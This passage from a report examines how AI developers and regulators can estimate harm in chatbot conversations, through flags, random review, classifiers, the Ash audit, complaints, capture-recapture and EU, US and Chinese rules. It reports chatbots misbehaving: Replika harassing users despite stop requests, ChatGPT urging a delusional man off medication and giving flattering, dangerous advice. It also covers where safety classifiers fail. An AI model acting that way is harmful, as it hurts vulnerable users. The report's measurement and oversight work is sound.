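Small medical trials can also miss rare harms. Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* describes a trial in which 100 patients used a Google chatbot to prepare for an appointment. Doctors monitored the sessions and could stop any that worried them. They stopped none, although in three cases they added safety information or corrected a minor error. By the rule of three, up to 3% of sessions with similar patients could still be bad enough to stop.

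The rule also holds only if reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. A reviewer without medical training could easily miss the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin. Some harm doesn't appear in the conversation, such as the damage done by a message the user sent to a partner and later regretted.

Reviewers can find more harm in the same time by reading more of the conversations where it is likely. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and 800 of those are among the 50,000 about health. A random sample of 3,000 from all the conversations would include about three harmful ones, while a random sample of 2,000 from the health group would include about 32, enough to see what is going wrong. To estimate the total amount of harm, the developer has to scale each group's result by the size of the group. It must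 also keep reading some conversations on other subjects, or it will miss harm in unexpected places.

Random review also means strangers read the private chats of users who have not complained. Asking permission first is fairer to users, but those who agree may use the assistant differently from those who refuse.

### Automated classifiers

A classifier can scan every conversation, so it can find harm too rare to show up in a sample of practical size. It can also find harmful conversations that users like, as Claude did when it rated conversations for *Who's in Charge?*. But like the number of flags, the classifier's count doesn't measure the total number of harmful conversations, because it misses some and wrongly marks some harmless ones.

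*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) corrects for both errors when it estimates how much false material language models produce. Applied to harmful conversations, the correction is the earlier formula for flags with recall in place of the reporting rate:

harmful conversations = conversations marked × precision ÷ recall

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that a classifier marks. If a classifier marks 2,000 conversations with a precision of 40% and a recall of 80%, an estimated 800 of those are harmful, out of an estimated total of 1,000 harmful conversations.

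A developer can measure recall, unlike the reporting rate, by running the classifier on conversations that experts have already labelled. The result may not hold for real users, who describe their problems in ways the experts did not anticipate. If recall in real use were 40% instead of 80%, the estimate from the same 2,000 marks would be 2,000 harmful conversations. The developer could check this by having people read some of the conversations that the classifier left unmarked.

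Classifiers are weakest where a harmful answer looks like a good one. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on the user's device, tested whether software could recognise failed answers from surface features alone. On the comparison models, the software scored between 0.54 and 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A wrong dose in a fluent sentence reads like a right one, so a classifier needs medical knowledge to tell them apart. If the classifier is built on the same model as the assistant, it may well make the same mistake.

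### The Ash audit

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) combined software with human review to audit Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. The audit covered one kind of failure, in which a user mentioned suicide or self-harm but did not receive crisis resources, such as a helpline number.

Ash has two safeguards against this. The chatbot itself can offer a helpline, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources when it confirms a risk. For the audit, the researchers added an AI judge that assessed each of 20,000 conversations four times. When the judge picked out a conversation that the classifier had not, two clinical psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

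| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Times out of four that the judge had to mark a conversation | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations the judge picked out | 576 | 224 |
| Of those, conversations the classifier had also detected | 300 | 156 |
| Conversations for the clinicians to read | 276 | 68 |
| Risks the clinicians confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed risks without crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

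The classifier had missed 80 real risks, but the chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of those conversations. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The classifier missed messages written only in this code, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and gave the resources.

All three failures concerned self-harm, not suicide. One user wrote only "SH", in the last message of the session. Another agreed to contact somebody after Ash encouraged it, but Ash gave no helpline number. With the third, Ash talked the user through an urge to cut themselves without mentioning a helpline, and the user left a comment praising the chatbot. The user may well have been right that the conversation helped, but a developer that read only complaints would not have learned that Ash had departed from its safety procedure.

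How rare these failures seem depends on which conversations are counted. The paper reports them as 0.015% of all conversations and 0.38% of those the judge picked out. Most conversations in both groups gave the chatbot no chance to fail, because they contained no risk or the classifier had already put up the banner. The chatbot failed in almost 4% of the 80 confirmed risks that the classifier missed.

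The paper acknowledges that the audit gives a minimum, because clinicians read only conversations that the judge had selected. It also reports a failure rate of 0 out of 20,000 for suicide risk, although clinicians read fewer than 350 of those conversations. Nobody read the roughly 19,200 that the judge passed over, so the rule of three does not apply. If clinicians had read a random 1,000 of them and found no failures, up to about 58 failures could still have remained among the rest.

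The researchers made the judge's filter stricter for the December batch. This spared clinicians many false alarms but could have hidden a case like any of the three from September, so the December result is not evidence that Ash improved.

Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, and all the conversations came from users who had agreed to let their data be used for research. The audit also covered only missing crisis resources, so it would not have counted a case where Ash encouraged a user's delusion. The method is still worth copying, particularly if an outside team also reads a random sample of what the judge rejects.

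### Asking randomly chosen users

A developer can survey users to find problems they noticed but never reported, and to learn what happened after the chat ended. If the developer also asks whether they sent a flag, it can roughly estimate how often users report the harm they recognise, as Instagram did with its survey of bad experiences. No AI developer appears to have published a similar survey for an assistant.

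Surveys work much better for common problems than for rare ones. Suppose 10,000 people respond to a survey, and five of them received a dangerous answer in the past week. If only 0.5% of the others report one by mistake, because they misread the question or are thinking of a refusal, the developer will get about 50 mistaken reports and five real ones. The developer should ask people to attach the conversation so a reviewer can check it.

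People who never discovered the harm cannot report it in a survey either, and those who liked a harmful response will probably describe it as a good experience. The people in most trouble may not answer. Drug use researchers have a similar problem, and *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* warns that surveys seriously under-count rare, stigmatised and vulnerable groups. Users in a mental health crisis could belong to all three groups.

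Health records can cover some of the people who do not flag harm. Reiter describes a Danish study by Olsen and colleagues of psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025. The study found 38 cases in which chatbot use had caused harm, for example by strengthening a delusion. These were fewer than 0.1% of the patients who had used the psychiatric service. Unlike a collection of complaints, the study can give a rate because it covers a known group of patients. That rate is probably too low, because a case could appear only if somebody mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down.

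### Complaints made outside the product

Complaints in app stores, on forums and to regulators can reveal that the reporting control has failed. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) examined Google Play reviews of the companion app Replika from September 2017 to October 2023. The researchers narrowed 154,315 reviews to 35,105 negative ones, used GPT-3.5 to pick out 1,040 that seemed to describe sexual harassment by the chatbot, and confirmed 800 of them.

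In 85 of those reviews, users complained that safety measures had not worked. Some had told the chatbot to stop, and others had chosen a relationship setting such as "brother" to prevent advances. One user said the chatbot kept trying to start a relationship "regardless of how often I downvote". A developer might see the downvotes in its own data, but the review also shows that the user expected them to change the chatbot's behaviour and saw no effect.

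People who complained about other chatbots had also failed to reach the company. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) used software to sort problems with seven chatbots that Reddit users had described, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Users of Claude, Gemini and Mistral said they got no reply to their feedback and support emails. In a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, a mother in Utah said ChatGPT was advising her delusional son not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a phone number, according to Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*.

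Outside complaints can also describe harm that no single response contains, so the user has no obviously bad answer to flag. A Reddit user with ADHD noticed that when they believed they couldn't do something, chatbots never questioned the belief and only helped them work around it. Another user compared a model update to watching a friend being "slowly lobotomized".

Some complaints record what happened after the user followed the advice, which a flag sent at the time cannot do. Gizmodo obtained FTC complaints in which ChatGPT's instructions had led to a sick puppy and to burned skin from cleaning a washing machine. In documents obtained by the news site FedScoop (2025), a user in Taiwan blamed ChatGPT's instructions for wiping storage drives that held evidence for a lawsuit. A bereaved parent complained that ChatGPT had brought up a joke about sexually assaulting a child during a conversation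 about their son's death. The parent immediately deleted the app and every conversation, but kept screenshots. If OpenAI then erased the chats from its systems, even a random sample taken later would have missed them.

The timing of complaints can point to their cause. Harassment complaints about Replika surged around September 2022, when its characters became able to send selfies. They peaked at about 3% of the month's reviews that December, when the company added erotic selfies from male characters. Complaints fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features. The peak came just before the media attention, so publicity probably did not cause it.

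None of these sources can provide a rate of harm. Gizmodo's request produced 93 FTC complaints about ChatGPT over a year, when the product had about 700 million weekly users. That is one complaint for every 7.5 million users, but the ratio mostly reflects how few people think of writing to a regulator about a chatbot. The user count is also worldwide, while the FTC is an American agency.

Many of the 93 complaints were not about harmful responses but about other problems, such as cancelling a subscription or fake ChatGPT sites. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, which covers about 200 complaints against several AI companies, mentions people who had confused Elon Musk's xAI with cryptocurrency services. Neither outlet could verify the complaints. The FTC's *2024 Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book* (2025) also cautions that the agency's figures come from unverified reports,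 not a survey.

The FTC knows that the complaints it receives greatly understate fraud losses. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025). The agency estimates that the true figure for 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion (The Spokesman-Review, *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*). People may have reported as little as 6% of the money they lost, even though losing money is far easier to notice than receiving bad medical advice.

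The Replika figures have a different weakness. Harassment complaints made up about 0.5% of all reviews collected, but people who write reviews are not a random sample of users. To save money, the researchers also left out reviews longer than 68 tokens (roughly 50 words), which were probably the most detailed. Of the 800 remaining complaints, 317 were too vague to show how the harassment had happened.

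Li and colleagues found that 58% of the problems they counted on Reddit concerned reliability and 6% concerned safety. These shares don't show how common each problem is, because users notice an outage or an invented source more easily than dangerous advice, and classification software might file a wrong dose under reliability. The researchers also collected top-ranking posts, which favours stories that other people enjoyed or found alarming. ChatGPT had an unusually large share of safety complaints, but comparisons of shares have the same weaknesses as the proportional reporting ratio.

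Publicity can change these counts too. When Arizona sued OpenAI in October 2026, FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* told readers how to file a complaint with the state and listed phone numbers. A rise in complaints from Arizona this winter would therefore not be enough to show that ChatGPT has become more dangerous there.

An outside complaint is most useful as a lead. After reading about the washing machine, a developer could search its own conversations for advice on mixing cleaning products, test the current model and add the subject to its random reviews.

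### Estimating the total from two sources

A developer with two incomplete lists of harmful conversations can estimate how many harmful conversations are on neither list. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Researchers catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If a tenth of the fish in a later catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the lake's fish.

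Suppose users' flags lead reviewers to 40 confirmed harmful conversations in a week, a classifier leads them to 200, and eight conversations are on both lists. Users flagged eight of the classifier's 200, or 4%. If they also flagged 4% of all harmful conversations, their 40 must be 4% of 1,000. In general, with *n₁* and *n₂* for the lengths of the lists and *m* for the overlap:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 200 / 8 = 1,000

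Users report about 4% of the harmful conversations, and the classifier detects about 20%. Together the two lists contain 232 different conversations out of an estimated total of about 1,000, so about 768 are on neither list.

Medical researchers have used this method on similar lists. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* matched reports to France's drug safety system with hospital records to estimate how many patients at one hospital had kidney damage from a medicine. The method requires every case to be real, and both lists to use the same definition and cover the same period. For an assistant, this means the same reviewers should confirm both lists using the same standard. The developer also has to match each flag to the right conversation before removing identifying details.

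With only eight matches, the estimate is very uncertain. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version of the formula for small samples, named after Chapman:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This gives about 915, with a 95% range of roughly 425 to 1,405 using the paper's formula for the margin of error. The reporting rate could therefore be from about 3% to 9%. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* explains that the number of missing cases cannot be measured accurately when the overlap is low.

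A larger overlap would narrow the range, but the formula would still rely on the assumption that the lists are independent, meaning that a flagged conversation is no more likely than any other harmful conversation to be on the classifier's list. That assumption is mistaken because both users and classifiers find obvious harm more easily. The table shows an invented week with 2,000 harmful conversations, in which the two lists are as long as before.

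| | Obvious harm | Subtle harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Users flag | 32 (8%) | 8 (0.5%) | 40 |
| Classifier finds | 160 (40%) | 40 (2.5%) | 200 |
| Expected on both lists | 12.8 | 0.2 | 13 |

The estimate is now 40 × 200 / 13, or about 615, less than a third of the true number. The developer would calculate a reporting rate of 6.5% when the true rate is 2%. Almost all the matches come from the obvious cases, which makes both lists look more complete than they are.

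Estimating each group separately would solve the problem in theory, since the formula gives the right answer within each column. But the expected overlap for subtle harm is only 0.2 conversations, so in most weeks there would be no matches and the formula would divide by zero. A worse problem is that the estimate leaves out any type of harm that neither source can find. If the assistant also flattered 5,000 people into bad decisions, but users liked the flattery and the classifier had no category for it, the estimate would not change.

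A developer can also create false matches by accident. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) shows that estimates can be seriously biased when one source refers cases to the other. This would happen if every flag triggered a closer scan by the classifier. Suppose the extra scan adds 22 of the flagged conversations to the classifier's list. The overlap rises from eight to 30, and the estimate drops from 1,000 to 296, although the assistant has not changed. The developer should count on the classifier's list only the conversations that the classifier would have found without the flag.

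The estimate can instead be too high when the sources catch different kinds of harm. A classifier tuned to catch misuse will mostly find people who asked for harmful material and don't want to complain, while flags come from people who asked an innocent question. The lists then rarely overlap, which inflates the estimate. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which compares records of deaths at work in Norway, quotes a warning that the method's assumptions cannot be directly tested.

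More sources can help, because the overlaps among three or more lists can reveal some of the links between them. Researchers often use only two. The review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* includes nine capture-recapture studies, eight of which matched French hospital data to only one other database. Complaints to regulators would make a poor third list, since the developer can seldom match an anonymous complaint to a conversation.

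A random sample is a better addition because chance alone decides which conversations it contains. It won't favour obvious harm if reviewers can recognise subtle harm when they read it. The developer also doesn't need any overlap between the sample and the flagged conversations. If reviewers read 10,000 of a week's million conversations and find ten harmful ones, the estimated total is 1,000, with a 95% range of about 480 to 1,840. Forty confirmed flags from that week would mean a reporting rate of about 4%, probably between 2% and 8%. The reading would take about 1,700 hours, or a week's work for about 42 people.

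## What do laws and standards require of reporting channels?

Most laws on reporting channels cover illegal content. Advice to take ibuprofen with warfarin is dangerous but probably not illegal content, so in many countries a company can decide whether to accept or answer flags about it. None of the main rules in the European Union, the United States or China appears to require a company to find out what share of harmful responses its users report.

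### Notices under the Digital Services Act

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. Article 16 covers hosting services, which store information provided by users at the users' request. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, these services must let any person or organisation, including non-users, report specific items they consider illegal. The reporting channel must be electronic, easy to access and user-friendly.

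The company also has to make it easy to submit a well-supported notice. In a full notice, the reporter explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact location, such as a web address, and states a good-faith belief that the notice is accurate. The reporter also gives a name and email address, except in cases of child sexual abuse. These requirements help explain why legal forms such as Mistral's are much longer than a thumbs-down menu.

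If the reporter leaves contact details, the company must confirm receipt "without undue delay". It must later tell the reporter what it decided, how to challenge the decision, and whether it used automated tools. Article 16 sets no deadline in days.

Even the largest platforms often fail to notify reporters of decisions properly. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, compared the audit reports that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires of these platforms for 2024/2025. Auditors gave more negative opinions on this duty than on any other, and 43% of the reports contained one.

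OpenAI's general promise to tell people about enforcement "as appropriate" is weaker than what Article 16 requires. CCDH reported 20 responses through OpenAI's European form and received one reply. If Article 16 covered those responses, OpenAI should have confirmed receipt of every report, but it is unclear whether the article covers what a chatbot writes in a private conversation.

### Does Article 16 cover a chatbot's reply?

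Information counts as hosted only if it comes from a user and the service stores it at the user's request. An assistant's reply in a saved chat may meet the second condition, because people expect to find the whole conversation when they return. It is harder to argue that the reply meets the first, because the model wrote it.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) conclude in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT's replies are not hosted content. They discuss an argument by Philipp Hacker and colleagues, who cite a European court ruling that a company can lose its host status by promoting users' content, and who argue that a company whose model writes the content is even less neutral. But Lorente and Gardhouse think users' prompts qualify as hosted content, since ChatGPT could not continue a conversation without storing them. They consider custom GPTs the clearest case, because people upload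 instructions and files that they expect OpenAI to keep.

On this reading, if someone writes illegal hate speech into a custom GPT's instructions, anyone can report it under Article 16 and is entitled to a decision. If ordinary ChatGPT produces the same words in a private chat, the user may have neither right. A shared conversation falls in between because a user has asked OpenAI to make the reply available to others.

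Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that public custom GPTs make ChatGPT an online platform, a type of hosting service with further duties. People who report content have at least six months to challenge an online platform's decision, including a decision to leave the content up. Qualified staff must supervise the review of each challenge, which cannot be fully automated.

The DSA protects hosts from liability for users' illegal content until they know about it, and a sufficiently clear notice can give them that knowledge. If "hosting" is read narrowly enough to exclude a chatbot's replies, the company may have no duty to process notices about them, but it also can't rely on the protection given to hosts.

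OpenAI's 2025 DSA report covers the ordinary chat interface, and the company offers ChatGPT users its form for reporting illegal content. OpenAI may be doing this out of caution rather than because it thinks the law requires it, so its practice doesn't settle the legal question.

The decision in the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, published on 31 August 2026, designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million in the six months to 30 September, according to OpenAI. The designation does not settle whether ChatGPT is a hosting service, because the DSA does not make clear whether search engines are hosting services. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that they are, but acknowledge that scholars disagree.

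The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat interface does not necessarily search the web. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function's risks as a system related to search. It is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate that function separately.

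The designation may matter more for dangerous advice than Article 16 does. By January 2027 OpenAI must start assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. Harmful answers can create those risks even when they are legal. OpenAI will also face independent audits and requests for data from approved researchers. A researcher could ask for the number of confirmed safety flags and an estimate, based on a random sample, of how common harmful answers are, although OpenAI would probably resist sharing private conversations.

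Until then, a European who receives a legal but dangerous answer has a more limited right under Article 12, which requires online services that the DSA covers to give users a quick and direct way to contact them that does not rely only on automated tools. OpenAI has designated an AI chat on its help site as this contact point and also lists a phone number. Article 12 does not require the company to investigate a complaint or tell the user what it decided.

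### Monitoring and incidents under the AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to collect and analyse data about how their systems perform after release. User flags would be an obvious source, but the article does not require a flag button. Article 73 also requires these providers to report serious incidents to national authorities, as the European Commission explains in *AI Act* (2025), a notice about its draft guidance. Such incidents include deaths and serious harm to health.

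The high-risk category covers particular uses, such as selecting job applicants, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A general assistant usually falls outside it.

A regulation amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market before the applicable postponed date do not have to meet the rules until their design changes significantly.

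Articles 72 and 73 are in a different part of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists them as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. But the postponed part includes the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much these two articles require before the later dates.

The amendment also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. It could use the template to ask companies how they estimate unreported harm.

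Since August 2025, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, including those behind the leading assistants, have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* describes the form the Commission has published for these reports.

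Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter is voluntary, as its lead drafters explain in Future of Life Institute's *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*. The chapter lists collecting user feedback and providing anonymous reporting channels as examples of ways to monitor a released model, but developers may choose other methods.

Incident reports have much stricter deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, gives 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health. Companies must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. They may group similar incidents if they meet the deadline for the earliest one.

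A flag could be the first sign of such an incident, for example if a daughter writes that her father followed the ibuprofen advice and died. With a six-day backlog, a company might have only four days left to report the death when somebody reads the flag. Or the company might argue that it did not know about the death until then. Accepting that argument would reward companies for reading flags slowly, so regulators should make clear that the deadline runs from the day a flag arrives.

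Article 85 of the AI Act also lets people complain directly to a national authority if they have grounds to think a company has broken the Act, but a bad answer alone is not enough. OpenAI has an AI Act form for customer support, including requests for technical documents, and for complaints about copyright compliance. A user who gets a dangerous medical answer has to report it through one of the company's other channels.

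### American laws and requests

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to maintain and publish a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. It does not require operators to accept reports about harmful replies or answer the people who send them. New York's companion chatbot law, in force since November 2025, also focuses on crisis procedures and on reminding users that they are talking to a machine.

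From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This total includes only cases in which the safeguard worked. If 1,000 users mention suicide and a chatbot refers 900 of them, its operator reports 900. If an update then causes the chatbot to miss half of the 1,000, the operator reports 500, and a reader could easily conclude that fewer users were in crisis.

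California's SB 53, which regulates the developers of the most powerful models, creates a reporting channel for the public, run by the state's Office of Emergency Services. The channel accepts reports of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, but a wrong answer about painkillers would not normally qualify.

The closest federal duty is in the Take It Down Act of 2025. Since May 2026, platforms for user-generated content have had to accept reports of intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI fakes, and remove the images within 48 hours of a valid request. A private chat with an assistant does not easily fit the Act's definition of such a platform.

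State attorneys general have asked for more than these laws require. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, about flattering and delusional replies. They asked the companies to set clear procedures for reporting incidents and to notify users who had received such replies. The letter creates no new duty, but if a company ignores it, the same officials might sue under consumer protection law.

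### Rules in China and Australia

China's rule fits assistants better than Europe's because it applies directly to generative AI services, regardless of whether a reply counts as hosted content. Article 15 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services has applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must set up convenient ways to complain, publish their procedure and response times, handle complaints promptly and tell people the result. The article does not limit complaints to illegal content.

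On paper, a user in China who reports dangerous medical advice is entitled to an answer, while a user in Europe or America may not be. The article does not require providers to publish how many complaints they receive, so outsiders cannot easily check whether users get those answers. Chinese law also forbids a wide range of political content, which users can report through the same channel.

Australia's online safety codes have covered AI companions since March 2026. They focus on keeping sexual material and content about self-harm away from children, partly through age checks. A company's duties depend on the type of service and its level of risk, so they may differ between a companion app and a general assistant. Australians can complain to the eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator, if they think a company has breached a code.

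### Standards and app stores

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, is voluntary. Its item MEASURE 3.3 recommends that organisations give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against a system's results. It goes further than most laws by also recommending that organisations include this feedback in the metrics they use to evaluate the system, so a company that followed it would have to use its flags as well as collect them.

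ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, includes a control called "External reporting", which requires organisations that adopt it to let interested parties report adverse impacts of their AI systems. The term "adverse impacts" is broad enough to include the ibuprofen advice. Companies can hire an auditor to certify that they meet the standard, but they can leave out a control if they justify the decision.

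Google Play's rule may affect more apps in practice. An Android app that generates content with AI, such as a chatbot, must let users report offensive content without leaving the app. Developers should also use the reports to improve their filtering and moderation. Google can remove an app that breaks the rule, and a small developer may fear that more than action by a regulator. But because the rule focuses on offensive content, a developer could let users report insults and provide no category for reporting a wrong medication dose.

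| Rule | Force in late 2026 | Who must offer a channel | For what | Reply owed | Numbers published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 15 and 16 | Binding | Hosting services | Content the reporter considers illegal | Receipt and decision | Notices, yearly; small firms exempt |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Binding, main high-risk rules postponed | No specific channel for users | Incidents go to authorities | No | No |
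| California SB 243 | Binding | No channel required | n/a | No | Crisis referrals, from July 2027 |
| China, Article 15 | Binding | Public generative AI services | Complaints and reports in general | Result | Response times, but no counts |
| NIST, MEASURE 3.3 | Voluntary | Organisations that adopt it | Problems and appeals | Not specified | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Organisations that adopt the control | Adverse impacts | Not specified | No |
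| Google Play | Condition of the store | Apps that generate content with AI | Offensive content | No | No |

### Complying with a button that few people use

A company can have a perfect record of replying to notices even if its reporting form is hard to find. Suppose it hides the form three menus deep and receives ten notices in a year. It confirms each one the same day, sends a careful decision and publishes the total. A regulator could still object that the form is not "easy to access", but the published figures would not show whether ten people or 10,000 had wanted to report something.

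Article 15 of the DSA requires hosting services to publish the number of notices they receive by type of alleged illegal content, the action they took, and the median time they took to act. For automated moderation, they must also publish indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error. The DSA has no matching requirement for the user channel, so companies don't have to discuss how often users don't report problems.

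The published times can also be misleading. OpenAI's 2025 report lists any time up to 30 minutes as "0 hours". Its figure for a broad category is the median of the subcategories' medians, not weighted by the number of notices in each. If one subcategory had 1,000 notices with a median of two hours and another had ten with a median of 100 hours, the category figure would be 51 hours, even though nearly all the notices were in the faster subcategory.

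These figures are also hard to find. OpenAI's main transparency page shows the number of government requests and child-exploitation reports, including 620 government requests for non-content data in the first half of 2026. Readers have to open the DSA report to find the number of user notices.

Regulators could test a reporting channel without waiting for companies to measure it. They could ask a few hundred ordinary users to report a harmless staged response and record how many found the form, how long it took and how many received a decision. This would show whether the reporting button is hard to find, but it would not measure the reporting rate.

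### Should companies publish how many reports they receive?

The case for publication is that outsiders otherwise have to take a company's word about harm in private chats. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers can see much of the content for themselves. When they wrote the essay, the draft AI Act contained about a dozen transparency measures for large models, but none concerned how people used the models.

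Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to object that experts are expensive, that the figures could damage their reputation or expose them to lawsuits, and that competitors could learn what people use their products for. They reply that the market is too concentrated for the last objection to matter much, and that AI companies already leave others to pay many of their costs. Their answer about reputation is less convincing. They hope that publishing no figures will come to look worse than publishing bad ones, but this will happen only if readers can tell a bad figure from an honest one.

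A raw count of reports makes that difficult, because it makes companies whose users report more look worse. The table compares two invented companies over one week.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful responses | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Reporting rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Confirmed safety flags | 50 | 10 |

Ranking the companies by confirmed flags would make B look five times as safe as A, although B gives twice as many harmful responses. Company A could match B's figure by making its button harder to find. Dividing the flags by the number of conversations would not correct this, because both companies have a million conversations. OpenAI warns that differences in design and user behaviour can make DSA figures hard to compare between services.

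This is a good reason not to rank companies by raw counts, but a weak reason not to publish any figures. The sampling that Narayanan and Kapoor propose would reveal the difference between A and B whether or not anyone complained. If each company had people read 50,000 of its conversations, they would expect to find about 50 harmful responses at A and 100 at B. Chance could shift those counts to anywhere from about 37 to 66 at A and 81 to 122 at B, so the difference would be fairly clear. With only 10,000 conversations each, the ranges would overlap.

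Reading 50,000 conversations at ten minutes each takes more than 8,000 hours, so a regulator might reasonably require this review only once a year and only from the largest companies. The companies would also have to use the same definition of harm, or those with stricter reviewers would look worse. Independent auditors could review part of each sample to check that the companies apply the definition consistently.

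If companies also had to publish their estimated reporting rates, A would no longer gain by hiding its button, because its rate would fall along with its count.
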